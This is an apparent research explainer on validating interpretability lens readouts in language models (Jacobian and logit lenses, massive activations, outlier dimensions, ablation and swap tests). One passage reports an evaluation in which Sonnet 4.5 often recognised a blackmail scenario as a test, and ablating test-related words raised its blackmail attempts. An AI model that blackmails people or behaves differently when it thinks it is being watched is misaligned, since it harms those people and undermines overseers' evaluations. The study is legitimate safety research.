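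When a lens is poorly matched to a model, even the model's final answer can appear in the readouts at only a few layers. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than 1,000th at each of the first seven layers and lower than 400th at the next two. The answer's rank reached single digits only at the last layer, so a filter that required a single-digit rank at two layers would have rejected it.

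### Four cases of late survival

Late survival looks like a stronger test than persistence because it connects the readout to what the model does, but readouts can survive or disappear for reasons unrelated to whether they are real.

| | Still near the top at the end | Gone before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Real content | An answer the model is about to give | An intermediate concept, a revised guess or a suppressed answer |
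| Artifact | A common word that the output also favours | A nonsense fragment, such as "vah" |

The filter works if most readouts are either upcoming answers or nonsense fragments. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent at the last workspace layer just before the model wrote it.

An artifact can survive because the lens and the model share their last steps. GPT-2's final step, for example, includes constant scores that favour common tokens, and these raise "the" in both the intermediate readout and the output. A default "the" therefore survives wherever the next word is "the". A looser test, such as appearing in the output's top ten, will count many more matches. A common word's survival is evidence only if the word survives more often than it does on unrelated prompts.

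We can express the value of the test as a ratio:

evidence from survival = P(survives if real) / P(survives if artifact)

Filtering by late survival can be useful for identifying a model's answers but misleading for the steps leading to them. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 60 per cent of real answer readouts survive and 10 per cent of artifacts do. Survival then multiplies the odds that a readout is real by 6, and disappearance multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If only 5 per cent of real readouts of intermediate concepts survive, survival multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, so it is evidence against the readout being real. Disappearance multiplies them by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence either way.

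### Intermediate concepts replaced by the next token

The last layers have to produce the next token, so the readout shifts to that token. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens returned "orange" as its top token over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" and then "seven" appeared at the same position before the readout switched to the next token.

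These words could not have survived, because the model was copying a sentence that contained none of them. But they matched the instruction, and the team found that such words almost never ranked first when there was no instruction.

In Sonnet 4.5, the switch comes at about layer 92, so testing for survival up to layer 90 would discard far fewer real concepts than testing for survival into the output. Braun and colleagues also got their best results from mid-to-late layers when they used the Jacobian lens to detect uncertainty. But the earlier endpoint would still miss some concepts, because the next step of a calculation replaces them well before layer 90. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* also reports that a few concepts appear only in early layers, although most reappear later.

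### English words on the way to another language

Researchers noticed this kind of replacement in translation before the Jacobian lens existed. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models, which were trained mainly on English text. When the 7-billion-parameter model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the intermediate layers decoded to "flower", and the correct "花" replaced it only towards the end. A late-survival filter would discard "flower", although it has the right meaning.

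It is less clear that the model was translating into English first. Wendler and colleagues also studied the activations without decoding them, and proposed that the middle layers represent concepts in a space closer to English words than to words in other languages. On this account, the middle layers do represent the concept of a flower, but the English word decoded from them depends partly on which rows of the unembedding matrix happen to be nearest.

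How much a filter would lose depends on the model. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the logit lens at earlier layers, such as "vegetables" when Llama-3.1-70B continued a Dutch prompt with "groenten". English equivalents were most common in Gemma-2-27b and least common in Aya-23-35B, which had more multilingual training. The study reports separately on words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch. The distinction matters for late survival too, because "water" would seem to survive into a Dutch output even if the model had switched from English to Dutch between layers.

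### Answers that later layers suppress

Late layers can also lower the probability of a word that was a serious candidate for the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) prompted a 28-layer model not to use a particular word and tracked that word's probability with the logit lens. The probability stayed near zero until about layer 21. It then kept rising when the model used the word anyway, but peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model avoided it. The word was a serious candidate in both cases, so its late survival indicated whether the model would follow the instruction but not whether the readout at layer 25 was spurious.

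*In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a similar pattern when the examples in a prompt had misleading labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens gave the correct answer almost 100 per cent of the time at layers 9 to 11, but never at layer 14. Even in the control condition, accuracy had fallen to 49 per cent by layer 14, so a filter that required answers to survive to that layer would have rejected about half of the correct readouts in that condition.

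The study argues that comparing the two conditions controls for bias in the lens. That holds for the gap at layer 14 but not for the shared success at layers 9 to 11, since a lens that favoured the correct word anyway would do well in both conditions. Patching activations between paired prompts gives better evidence because it doesn't use a lens. Patching the five most important layers recovered 89 per cent of the difference between the conditions.

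Some suppressed answers remain readable to the end. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the true answers that Minerva-7B suppresses but that still reach the top ten of the Jacobian lens. It found 25 between 61 and 94 per cent of the way through the model, and 17 in the last 6 per cent. A late-survival filter would therefore have removed at least eight of the 25.

Even in a task as simple as counting letters, models often seem to encode the right answer but fail to output it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Yet linear probes could identify the count from the activation at the end of the word with more than 80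 per cent accuracy at most layers, even on words not used to train them. The count was also present when the model answered incorrectly.

To find where it was lost, Datta and colleagues took about 100 incorrect answers and used the logit lens to track a gap:

gap = P(the answer the model gave) − P(the correct answer)

The gap grew mainly at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the probability of the model's usual wrong answer by about 30 percentage points. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the increase averaged about 7 points, and nearly all the suppression came from the feed-forward part of the last layer, which processes each position separately.

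The probes are good evidence that the models encode the count, but the growing gap is weaker evidence that late layers suppress it. The team selected incorrect answers, which guaranteed a positive gap at the output. If both digits have almost no probability in the middle layers, the gap starts near zero and has to grow as the prediction forms, even if the correct digit was never ahead. Some of the information is also lost earlier, since probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Patching, which doesn't use a lens, gave limited support for late suppression. Restoring the activity of one attention head in Qwen's last layer made the model favour the correct count less.

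Qwen's wrong answers show that survival can also mislead in the other direction. The model answered "1" most of the time, whatever the word. A "1" in a late readout would survive into the output and pass the filter, but it would be almost no evidence of how many letters the model had counted. The correct count could be present in the activations and still fail the filter.

### Rank trajectories as a measure of confidence

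The path a token takes through the layers can still be informative for a different purpose. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, tested whether it predicts when a model's output is correct. The project used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct next token through every layer of Qwen3-0.6B, and calculated three features:

- monotonicity, the share of steps between layers at which the rank improved
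- entry speed, which is higher the earlier the token entered the top 100
- persistence, the share of layers at which the token was in the top ten

The confidence score is a weighted sum of these features. Rathi fitted the weights to the data, and persistence received by far the largest, at 0.861. On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, the score ranked a correct prediction above an incorrect one 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for the softmax probability at the output. For tokens where the softmax probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, it did better than the score, at 83.7 per cent against 60.1. Tokens that rose sharply only in the last quarter of the layers were wrong 86.1 per cent of the time, even when Rathi accepted synonyms.

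The comparison gives the new score an advantage because its features track the correct token, which requires knowing the answer. A prediction is correct only if that token ranks first at the last layer, which already gives the token some persistence. If the correct token never enters the top ten, its persistence is zero and the prediction must be wrong. Using the score on a running model would require tracking the model's own top token instead, and the score could then perform quite differently.

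LayerLens also tracks the text's next token, which is a different target from that of someone checking a readout. It would never track "Mars" in a question about the planet's colour, because "Mars" is not the next token, but it would count a default "the" as a success wherever the text continued with "the".

In another result from the project, Rathi recorded the first layer at which the correct token's rank stayed the same for five consecutive layers, using the last layer if this never happened. The average was layer 21.9 of 28 for conjunctions and 27.9 for proper nouns, so proper nouns almost never settled before the end. A filter that required a stable rank over the last few layers would therefore keep many more conjunctions like "and" than names like "Peru", even when the model was about to write those words.

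## Filtering by activation norm and outlier dimensions

Entropy, persistence and late survival all use the readout, but we can also screen the activation before decoding it. One property we could check is the activation's length, which the readout doesn't show because the final normalisation removes it. In many language models, though, we shouldn't trust longer activations more, because the longest ones are nearly the same for every text.

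### Three ways to measure strength

The norm of a vector is its length, but a filter based on norm can measure three different things. Write h for the activation and v for a token's lens direction, the direction that raises the token's score when h moves along it. For the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives this direction as:

v = J_lᵀ Γ w_t

where w_t is the token's row of W_U and Γ is the learned gain of the final normalisation. For the logit lens, J_l is the identity.

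| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Length of the activation | \|h\| |
| Component along the token's direction | v · h / \|v\| |
| Share of variance explained by that component | (v · h)² / (\|v\|² \|h\|²) |

The share is the square of the cosine between h and v. (Strictly, it is a share of squared length unless we first subtract the average activation.)

These measures can rank readouts differently. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, and one activation has a length of 100 and a component of 12 along the direction for "Peru". Another has a length of 3,000 and a component of 40 along the direction for "Garland". "Garland" is stronger by both length and component, but its cosine is only 0.013, compared with 0.12 for "Peru". Cosines between unrelated directions have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so "Garland" is less than one standard deviation above chance. "Peru" is nearly eight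 above, but it still explains only 1.4 per cent of its activation's variance.

To test for a single concept, Gurnee and colleagues use either the raw score v · h or the cosine between v and h. The raw score is fine within one readout, but the cosine is safer for comparing positions because normalisation rescales each position differently.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single coordinates thousands of times larger than the rest. They count a coordinate as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Massive values appeared in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They emerged at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

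The team then set four of these values to zero while the model ran. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 per cent, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting the values to their averages over other texts had almost no effect. The model therefore depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

They are closely connected with *attention sinks*, positions that receive a lot of attention whatever their meaning. The weights in an attention head have to add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to copy. In trained models, much of the weight then goes to the first token.

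*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive values form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, and late blocks cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. The blocks in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates. In all seven models tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive values when placed first in the text, so the resulting large norm reflects the token's position far more than its meaning. In Llama 2 7B, the activations of different tokens with massive values also pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines near 1, so a lens will return almost the same readout for all of them.

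The positions to exclude depend on the model. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have massive values only at the first token, while Mistral-7B and Phi-2 also have them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Researchers still disagree about how these values arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which their direction stays stable. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single input coordinate switches them on, and that an assumption behind an earlier explanation roughly holds in only one of six models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) identifies the components that produce attention sinks in that model, but finds that architectures lacking any one of them still form sinks.

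Some models have sinks without unusually long activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation after each block reduced the largest coordinate from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the sink ratio, a measure of how strongly heads favour sinks. A further variation reduced the largest coordinate to 92. A length filter could miss the sinks in such a model, so it helps to also check which positions receive the most attention.

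### How one coordinate can choose the word

If one coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate activation is 1,000 and the rest have size 1, the activation's length is √(1,000² + 4,095), or about 1,002. RMSNorm rescales it to a length of √4,096, or 64, by multiplying every coordinate by about 0.064. The large coordinate becomes about 64 and the others shrink to about 0.06.

Now suppose that the entries of W_U vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. The large coordinate changes a typical token's logit by 64 × 0.02, or about 1.3. The other 4,095 coordinates partly cancel and together change it by only about 0.08. Even if their contribution to the logit for "Peru" is ten standard deviations above average, it adds only 0.8. The large coordinate adds about 5.7 to the logit of the token with the largest of the 128,000 entries in that coordinate's column, so that token ranks first on every prompt.

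If we set the large coordinate to 1 before decoding, the others keep their size after normalisation. "Peru" then gains about 13 and easily ranks first. This edit changes only the copy that goes to the lens, so it doesn't break the model, whereas zeroing the coordinate during the run would.

The Jacobian lens can have the same problem. When h is multiplied by J_l, the large coordinate contributes 1,000 times one fixed column of J_l. Unless that column is very small, the result points in nearly the same direction for every prompt.

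### Signals the unembedding barely reads

The example assumes that W_U weights the large coordinate as heavily as any other, which isn't true of every model. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) uses singular value decomposition to sort the directions of the residual stream by how heavily W_U weights them. Cancedda calls the 5 per cent with the least weight "dark". In LLaMA2 13B, these are 256 of the 5,120 directions.

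At the first token, the feed-forward part of layer 3 writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector that remains until the last few layers erase it. Like the output of an entropy neuron, this vector adds little to any logit but shrinks them all through the normalisation. If the large coordinate in the example were completely dark, the remaining logits would have a spread of about 0.08 and the readout would be almost flat. A sink position can therefore produce either the same confident word every time or a nearly uniform distribution, depending on how W_U maps the massive coordinates to logits.

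Cancedda also tested whether the dark directions carry information that a lens would miss. Removing them from the residual stream made the model much worse at predicting text. Replacing the dark part at each position with the dark part from the same position in another text did less harm. This swap left the first token unchanged because every text begins with the same start marker. Removing the dark part of the first token alone again made predictions much worse. This is good evidence that the dark directions mainly support the attention sink, at least in LLaMA2. A lens that ignores them probably misses little that matters for predicting the next token.

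A few later tokens also attracted a lot of attention. From about layer 13, their activations had an unusually large dark part, but their cosine with the first token's activation was close to zero, so searching for activations that resemble the first token's would miss them. Measuring how much of each activation is dark would be a better test.

The directions that W_U reads most strongly cause a different problem. Cancedda found that the strongest one closely tracks how common each token is. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found that both the strongest and the weakest directions influence the logits of common tokens much more than the directions in between do. They studied vectors that summarise whole texts, which the logit lens decoded to frequent, uninformative words. Removing the strongest and weakest directions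 from these vectors improved their scores on standard tests by up to 14.1 per cent. The same filter could reduce default words in a lens readout, but it would need testing on middle layers, because these vectors came from the final layer.

### Coordinates that are large at every position

Massive values appear at a few positions. *Outlier dimensions* are coordinates that are large for most tokens, so excluding sink positions doesn't remove them.

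*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and found that such coordinates can badly distort it. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99 per cent of the average similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, the similarities computed after removing three coordinates explained only 23 per cent of the variation in the original ones. The same distortion could affect any filter that uses the cosine between an activation and a lens direction.

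Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the coordinates that contributed most to similarity, one at a time, and found that these coordinates did not dominate the models' predictions. Sun and colleagues saw LLaMA2 collapse when they removed massive values, perhaps because they intervened at a different depth. They removed the values where these first appear, before most of the attention layers that rely on them, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel changed only the last four layers.

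Outlier dimensions can also be useful. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 passages. They defined an outlier dimension as one whose median size is among the top 1 per cent of all values in the layer. Pythia 12B had 36 of them out of 5,120. When they kept only those 36, the model predicted 195 different tokens across all the passages, and "the" accounted for 15,272 predictions. With 36 randomly chosen dimensions, it predicted about 7,250 different tokens, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the narrow range.

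OPT-13B predicted "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages when it used only its four outlier dimensions. Much as in the worked example, a few coordinates selected one word almost regardless of the text. But in the complete model, the contributions of those four dimensions to the logit of "I" nearly cancelled out. A large coordinate therefore may not affect the readout, and we have to decode with and without it to find out.

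Removing the outlier dimensions from Pythia reduced its accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, because those dimensions favor common words, which are often correct predictions. That loss is acceptable when looking for intermediate concepts, but not when estimating the next token. Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions were not outliers earlier in the model, so they have to be identified separately for each layer.

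### The failed replication on GPT-2

The 2026 attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 shows how outlier dimensions can make a lens look better than it is. The main test decoded 60 prompts with GPT-2 Small and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank for the correct token was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. It also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which is closer to what the lens is for. On GPT-2 Medium, its one nominal win in 23 layers was a tie or a loss, because it ranked the correct token 221st and the logit lens ranked it 220th.

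The experimenter then kept only the largest 1 per cent of entries in each Jacobian matrix. The Jacobian lens now won at 7 of 11 layers, but its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The surviving entries came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The thresholded lens returned common tokens almost regardless of the prompt, and it scored well because common tokens are often the next token.

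Token frequency affected the original test too. GPT-2's last step adds a constant score to each token that favours common ones, and this helps both lenses. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, so frequency doesn't explain the difference.

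Leaving out the first positions when fitting the matrix helped far more than using more text. The mean rank at early layers was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped, and 408 with 32 skipped. Massive values at the first token may explain part of this, because a tiny change before they form could have a huge effect on them and dominate the average derivative. They can't easily explain the improvement from 16 to 32, since GPT-2 has massive values only at the first token. Another possible reason is that later positions have fewer positions after them, which makes their Jacobians closer to the identity, and so more like the logit lens. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describe the extreme case, where including the last position adds a spurious component close to the identity because no positions follow it. The benefit of skipping seems to depend on the model,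 since it made little difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The replication is good evidence that the Jacobian lens predicts GPT-2's output badly, but weak evidence about whether the lens finds intermediate concepts. The lens predicts the output badly even in Sonnet 4.5, and the replication didn't test known intermediate concepts. The replication was also small, fitting the lens on 30 sequences at first and later on 150, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, and its largest model had 355 million parameters. GPT-2 is an unfavourable case for any rival to the logit lens, because the logit lens works unusually well on it.

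The code passed two checks. Replacing the matrix with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the calculated derivatives matched direct measurements. These checks wouldn't reveal a poor choice of layers or positions. The person who fitted the Olmo lenses made four similar mistakes, and every version returned plausible numbers. For example, decoding the input to a layer instead of its output still gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens.

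A separate test on GPT-2 Medium suggests that the matrix can be repaired. Its strongest channels amplified their input about ten times as much as the part that passes straight through the residual stream, and they gave more weight to grammar and punctuation than to meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity to the matrix improved its agreement with the output at every layer, and at layer 12 it scored slightly higher than the logit lens (0.294 against 0.275). Some improvement was inevitable, because adding the identity mixes in the logit lens, and the small margin at layer 12 is only weak evidence that the repaired matrix is better.

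### A practical rule

Norm is most useful for finding readouts to exclude. We first compare each activation's norm with the median norm at its layer. The first position should be excluded whatever its norm, because in most models its activation can't depend on the rest of the text. Other positions should be excluded if their norms are many times the median or if they behave as attention sinks.

At the remaining positions, we list the largest coordinates at each layer, set them to their average over unrelated texts, and decode again. If "Garland" disappears and "Peru" stays, the variation in those coordinates was producing "Garland". If "Garland" stays, it could still come from the averages we put back, so we should also decode with those coordinates set to zero. A word that still appears after both edits doesn't depend on the outlier dimensions, though it could still be spurious for another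 reason.

For a word chosen in advance, we then measure its cosine with the activation and compare it with the same word's cosines on unrelated texts. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before measuring similarity. This works for comparing activations with each other, but it is risky before decoding because W_U was trained on coordinates at their original sizes. Standardising the word's cosine instead avoids this problem.

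Excluding positions by token type would be too crude. Full stops and commas often hold massive values, but they can also hold some of the most interesting content. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, "elephant" was a top readout at a comma in the prompt. When they made the model claim to have detected a thought, "elephant" was also the one it was most likely to report. Removing all punctuation would have discarded that readout, whereas a norm filter would remove the comma only if its activation had an unusually large norm.

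### Why a small share can still matter

A threshold on the share of variance high enough to exclude accidental matches would also exclude much of the real content. If the 25 or so lens directions active at once in Sonnet 4.5 overlapped little and equally divided 10 per cent of the variance, the most they ever explain together, each would explain 0.4 per cent, a cosine of 0.063. With 4,096 dimensions, that would be about four standard deviations above chance. The best accidental match among 128,000 random directions would be slightly higher, at about 4.45 standard deviations. Comparing a preselected word with its own baseline avoids this problem.

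Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the small readable part can have most of the influence. They extracted vectors for many concepts and split each into a part made of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part had a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, and tried to swap its choice for another. Swapping along the lens part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the remainder scaled to the same strength.

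## Testing a readout by intervention and independent evidence

Screening by entropy, persistence or norm does not change the model's activations. A stronger test is to change the activation and run the remaining layers. If a readout of "Peru" reflects a representation the model uses to name a currency, removing that representation should make the answer worse, and replacing it with the one for Japan should change the answer to "yen".

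### Three edits to an activation

All three edits use a token's lens direction v. *Steering* adds a multiple of it to the activation:

h' = h + αv

*Ablation* removes whatever the activation already has along that direction:

h' = h − (v · h / |v|²) v

A *swap* exchanges two words. Gurnee and colleagues write the activation as an amount c_s of the source word's direction, an amount c_t of the target word's direction, and a remainder at right angles to both. Exchanging the two amounts gives:

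h' = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

An activation with 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 6 of "ant", and the rest of the activation stays the same.

Steering is the weakest test of a readout because it can work even if the activation didn't already represent the word. A strong enough "lightning" vector will make a model talk about lightning on a prompt about tax. The effects of ablation and swapping depend on what the activation contains. Ablation changes nothing if v · h is zero, and a swap changes nothing if the two amounts being swapped are equal.

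### Choosing a control

Any large change to an activation can disturb the output, so an edit needs to be compared with a random change of the same size. Ablating a random direction typically changes the activation too little. In the earlier example, the activation has a component of 12 along "Peru" but typically only about 1.6 along a random direction, so the random change has to be scaled up to 12 for a fair comparison.

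Even a random direction of the same length is a lenient control. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next feed-forward block amplified lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. The lens direction for an unrelated word would therefore probably disturb the output more than a random direction would, which makes it a better control. The lens direction for another word from the same category, such as a different country, is better still.

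*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used an unrelated word as a control in tests on a Qwen model and two models that run the same layers several times, Ouro and Huginn. Ablating the direction for the concept the question was about left 72 per cent of correct answers intact in Qwen, 71 per cent in Ouro and 61 per cent in Huginn, whereas ablating the unrelated word's direction left all of them intact. The concept clearly matters more, but the activation probably contained less of the unrelated word, so part of the gap may come from a difference in the size of the edits.

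KL divergence measures any change in the output, including damage. If the direction for "Garland" overlaps a background component that later layers rely on, ablating that direction could change the output a lot even though "Garland" has nothing to do with the prompt. A swap test is much harder to pass by accident, because the output has to change to one particular answer.

### Results for the Jacobian lens

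On multi-hop prompts, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed Sonnet 4.5's output about twice as much as ablating the logit or tuned lens's direction, measured by KL divergence. In all three Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues tested, swaps along Jacobian-lens directions also produced the predicted answer more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions.

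One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap was tested on 50 two-step questions like this one, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category. After the swap, the predicted answer ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

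In the earlier task where the model thinks of an item and names it, swapping along the lens-aligned part of a concept vector brought the new item into the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping along the rest of the vector did so in 5 per cent, and swapping pure lens vectors did so in 88 per cent.

The remainder had a larger effect on two-step questions. The team built a vector for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it in the same way. Swapping the lens-aligned part produced the predicted answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. But when the team held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values throughout, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent. Most of its effect therefore came from later layers turning it into something the lens could read. A concept can evidently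 be present at a layer and influence the answer before the lens can return its name.

### The steering objection

The Jacobian lens defines a token's direction by its tendency to make the model output that token. Nanda objects that steering along this direction may do only that. If a model outputs "Rugby" after an edit towards "Rugby", this doesn't show that it was representing sport in those terms. The objection applies fully to the 88 per cent result, which is close to what we should expect from the way the lens is built.

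It applies much less to the spider question, where the edit adds "ant" and the model says "6". If the direction for "ant" happened to contain some of the direction for "6", swapping the answers directly should start to work at the same depth as swapping the animals. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers. Nanda accepts this as evidence against the explanation, although in a replication with Qwen3.6-27B, editing the intermediate concept and editing the answer worked about equally well on some prompts.

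Arithmetic gives a cleaner test because the same number can replace the results of different steps. In the earlier problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results are 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5 much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the edit only made the model more likely to output "63", both replacements would have favoured that answer.

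In one case, removing a word made the model more likely to say it. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Ablating "France" between layers 38 and 54 raised the probability of the wrong answer, "France", about fivefold. An equally large edit along another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. The model apparently needs the early representation of France to avoid saying "France". Between layers 75 and 92, however, the same ablation made "France" less likely under either instruction, as the objection predicts. Edits close to the output are therefore much weaker evidence about what the model was computing.

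The objection is hardest to answer when the model writes a long response, because each word affects the ones after it. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses in which Sonnet 4.5 called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that deleting those words from the output vocabulary might also have stopped the model from mentioning a test, and a model that has just written "this is a test" will probably behave differently from one that hasn't.

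About 52 of the 180 unedited responses never mentioned a test, and none of these attempted blackmail. With the ablation, about 7 per cent of the responses that didn't mention a test attempted it. If the blackmail rate depended only on whether a response mentioned a test, the chance of no attempts in 52 responses would be about 2 per cent. This is rough evidence that the ablation has a real effect, which Nanda also expects. But the unedited responses that didn't mention a test may differ from the ablated ones in other ways, and they all came from just six prompts. A control that ablated unrelated words by the same amount would help more than further runs.

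### Confirming a readout without the lens

An error in a lens direction affects both the readout and any test that edits activations along that direction. We can avoid this by building the edit from activations alone. For the same arithmetic problem in Opus 4.5, the team averaged the activations over many prompts where the first step gave another value v, subtracted the average over prompts where it gave 21, and added the difference at a single layer.

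This changed the answer to the one implied by v only at around layer 71, where the Jacobian lens first ranked "21" at the top. The equivalent edit for 42 worked at around layer 79, again matching the lens, and the edit for 49 worked only in the last few layers. The agreement is good evidence that the lens was right about both the numbers and the layers where they appear. Such edits take more work than an ordinary ablation because they need many prompts in which the concept takes known values, but they are the better test when a conclusion depends on one readout.

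### Odd tokens that turned out to matter

Some tokens that look like noise still pass these tests. Nanda's team fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen3.6-27B and kept finding the Chinese phrase 什么意思, "what does it mean", in readouts from English text. It appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line," and shortly afterwards the readout changed to "poem" and "song". When the prompt began with "A poem:", the phrase largely disappeared. The team calls such words *meta-tokens* because they describe the kind of processing under way rather than its subject.

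To see whether the phrase mattered, they steered against it on puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unedited model explained the pun on "beat", while the steered model listed the health benefits of eggs. They collected 50 responses to each prompt and had another language model judge them. Across prompts, steering against the phrase consistently made the model worse at recognising what kind of text it had been given. Steering against random tokens had little or no effect, even though they also searched for the strongest setting that kept the output coherent for those tokens. The steering objection is weak here because the model was answering in English and was not about to write the Chinese phrase.

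The team found a similar role for 大概率, "most likely", on open-ended questions. The model normally listed several kinds of shop when asked where John went for more pencils. When the team suppressed the phrase, the model answered that he went to the stationery store.

A third example gave a mixed result. On questions about the lowest common multiple of two numbers, "gcd" appeared in the middle layers. One way to find the lowest common multiple is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. Editing along the lens direction for "gcd" had no causal effect. But when the team used average activations to find directions for the *value* of the divisor, and changed 9 to 3, the model's answer for 27 and 90 went from 270 to 810. The product of 27 and 90 is 2,430, which gives 270 when divided by 9 and 810 when divided by 3. The word therefore correctly named something the model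 was using, even though editing along the word's own direction had no effect.

These are the team's best cases. An automated search through a wide range of texts found few others, and most of the frequent candidates were predictable from the wording of the prompt. Odd tokens are worth testing by intervention before anyone dismisses them, but we shouldn't expect most to pass.

### What a failed causal test means

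Ablating 什么意思 in the ordinary way generally did nothing. Only steering against it worked, and the team's explanation is that the lens direction is an imperfect match for the one the model uses. Suppose the activation contains an amount a of the concept's true direction u, and the lens direction has a cosine of c with u. After ablation, the amount left along u is:

a(1 − c²)

If the cosine between the lens direction and the concept's direction is 0.9, ablating the lens direction removes 81 per cent of the concept. If the cosine is 0.5, ablation removes only 25 per cent, and the model's behaviour may well not change. Steering can cancel all of it by subtracting a/c along the lens direction, where a is the size of the concept and c is the cosine. With a cosine of 0.5, that means subtracting 2a, which also adds an unwanted change of about 1.7a at right angles to the concept. Strong steering therefore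 makes a missed effect less likely but accidental damage more likely, so the matched control is even more important for steering than for ablation.

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that, in one of the looped models, ablating a single direction in the second pass did not affect the answer, because the next pass reconstructed the missing content. Ablating ten directions at once did affect it. In Qwen, the wider ablation lowered the share of answers that stayed correct from 72 to 64 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for its control.

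A concept may also be present but irrelevant to the output being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for all of these tasks, so someone who tested only the continuation would have wrongly concluded that the readout was spurious.

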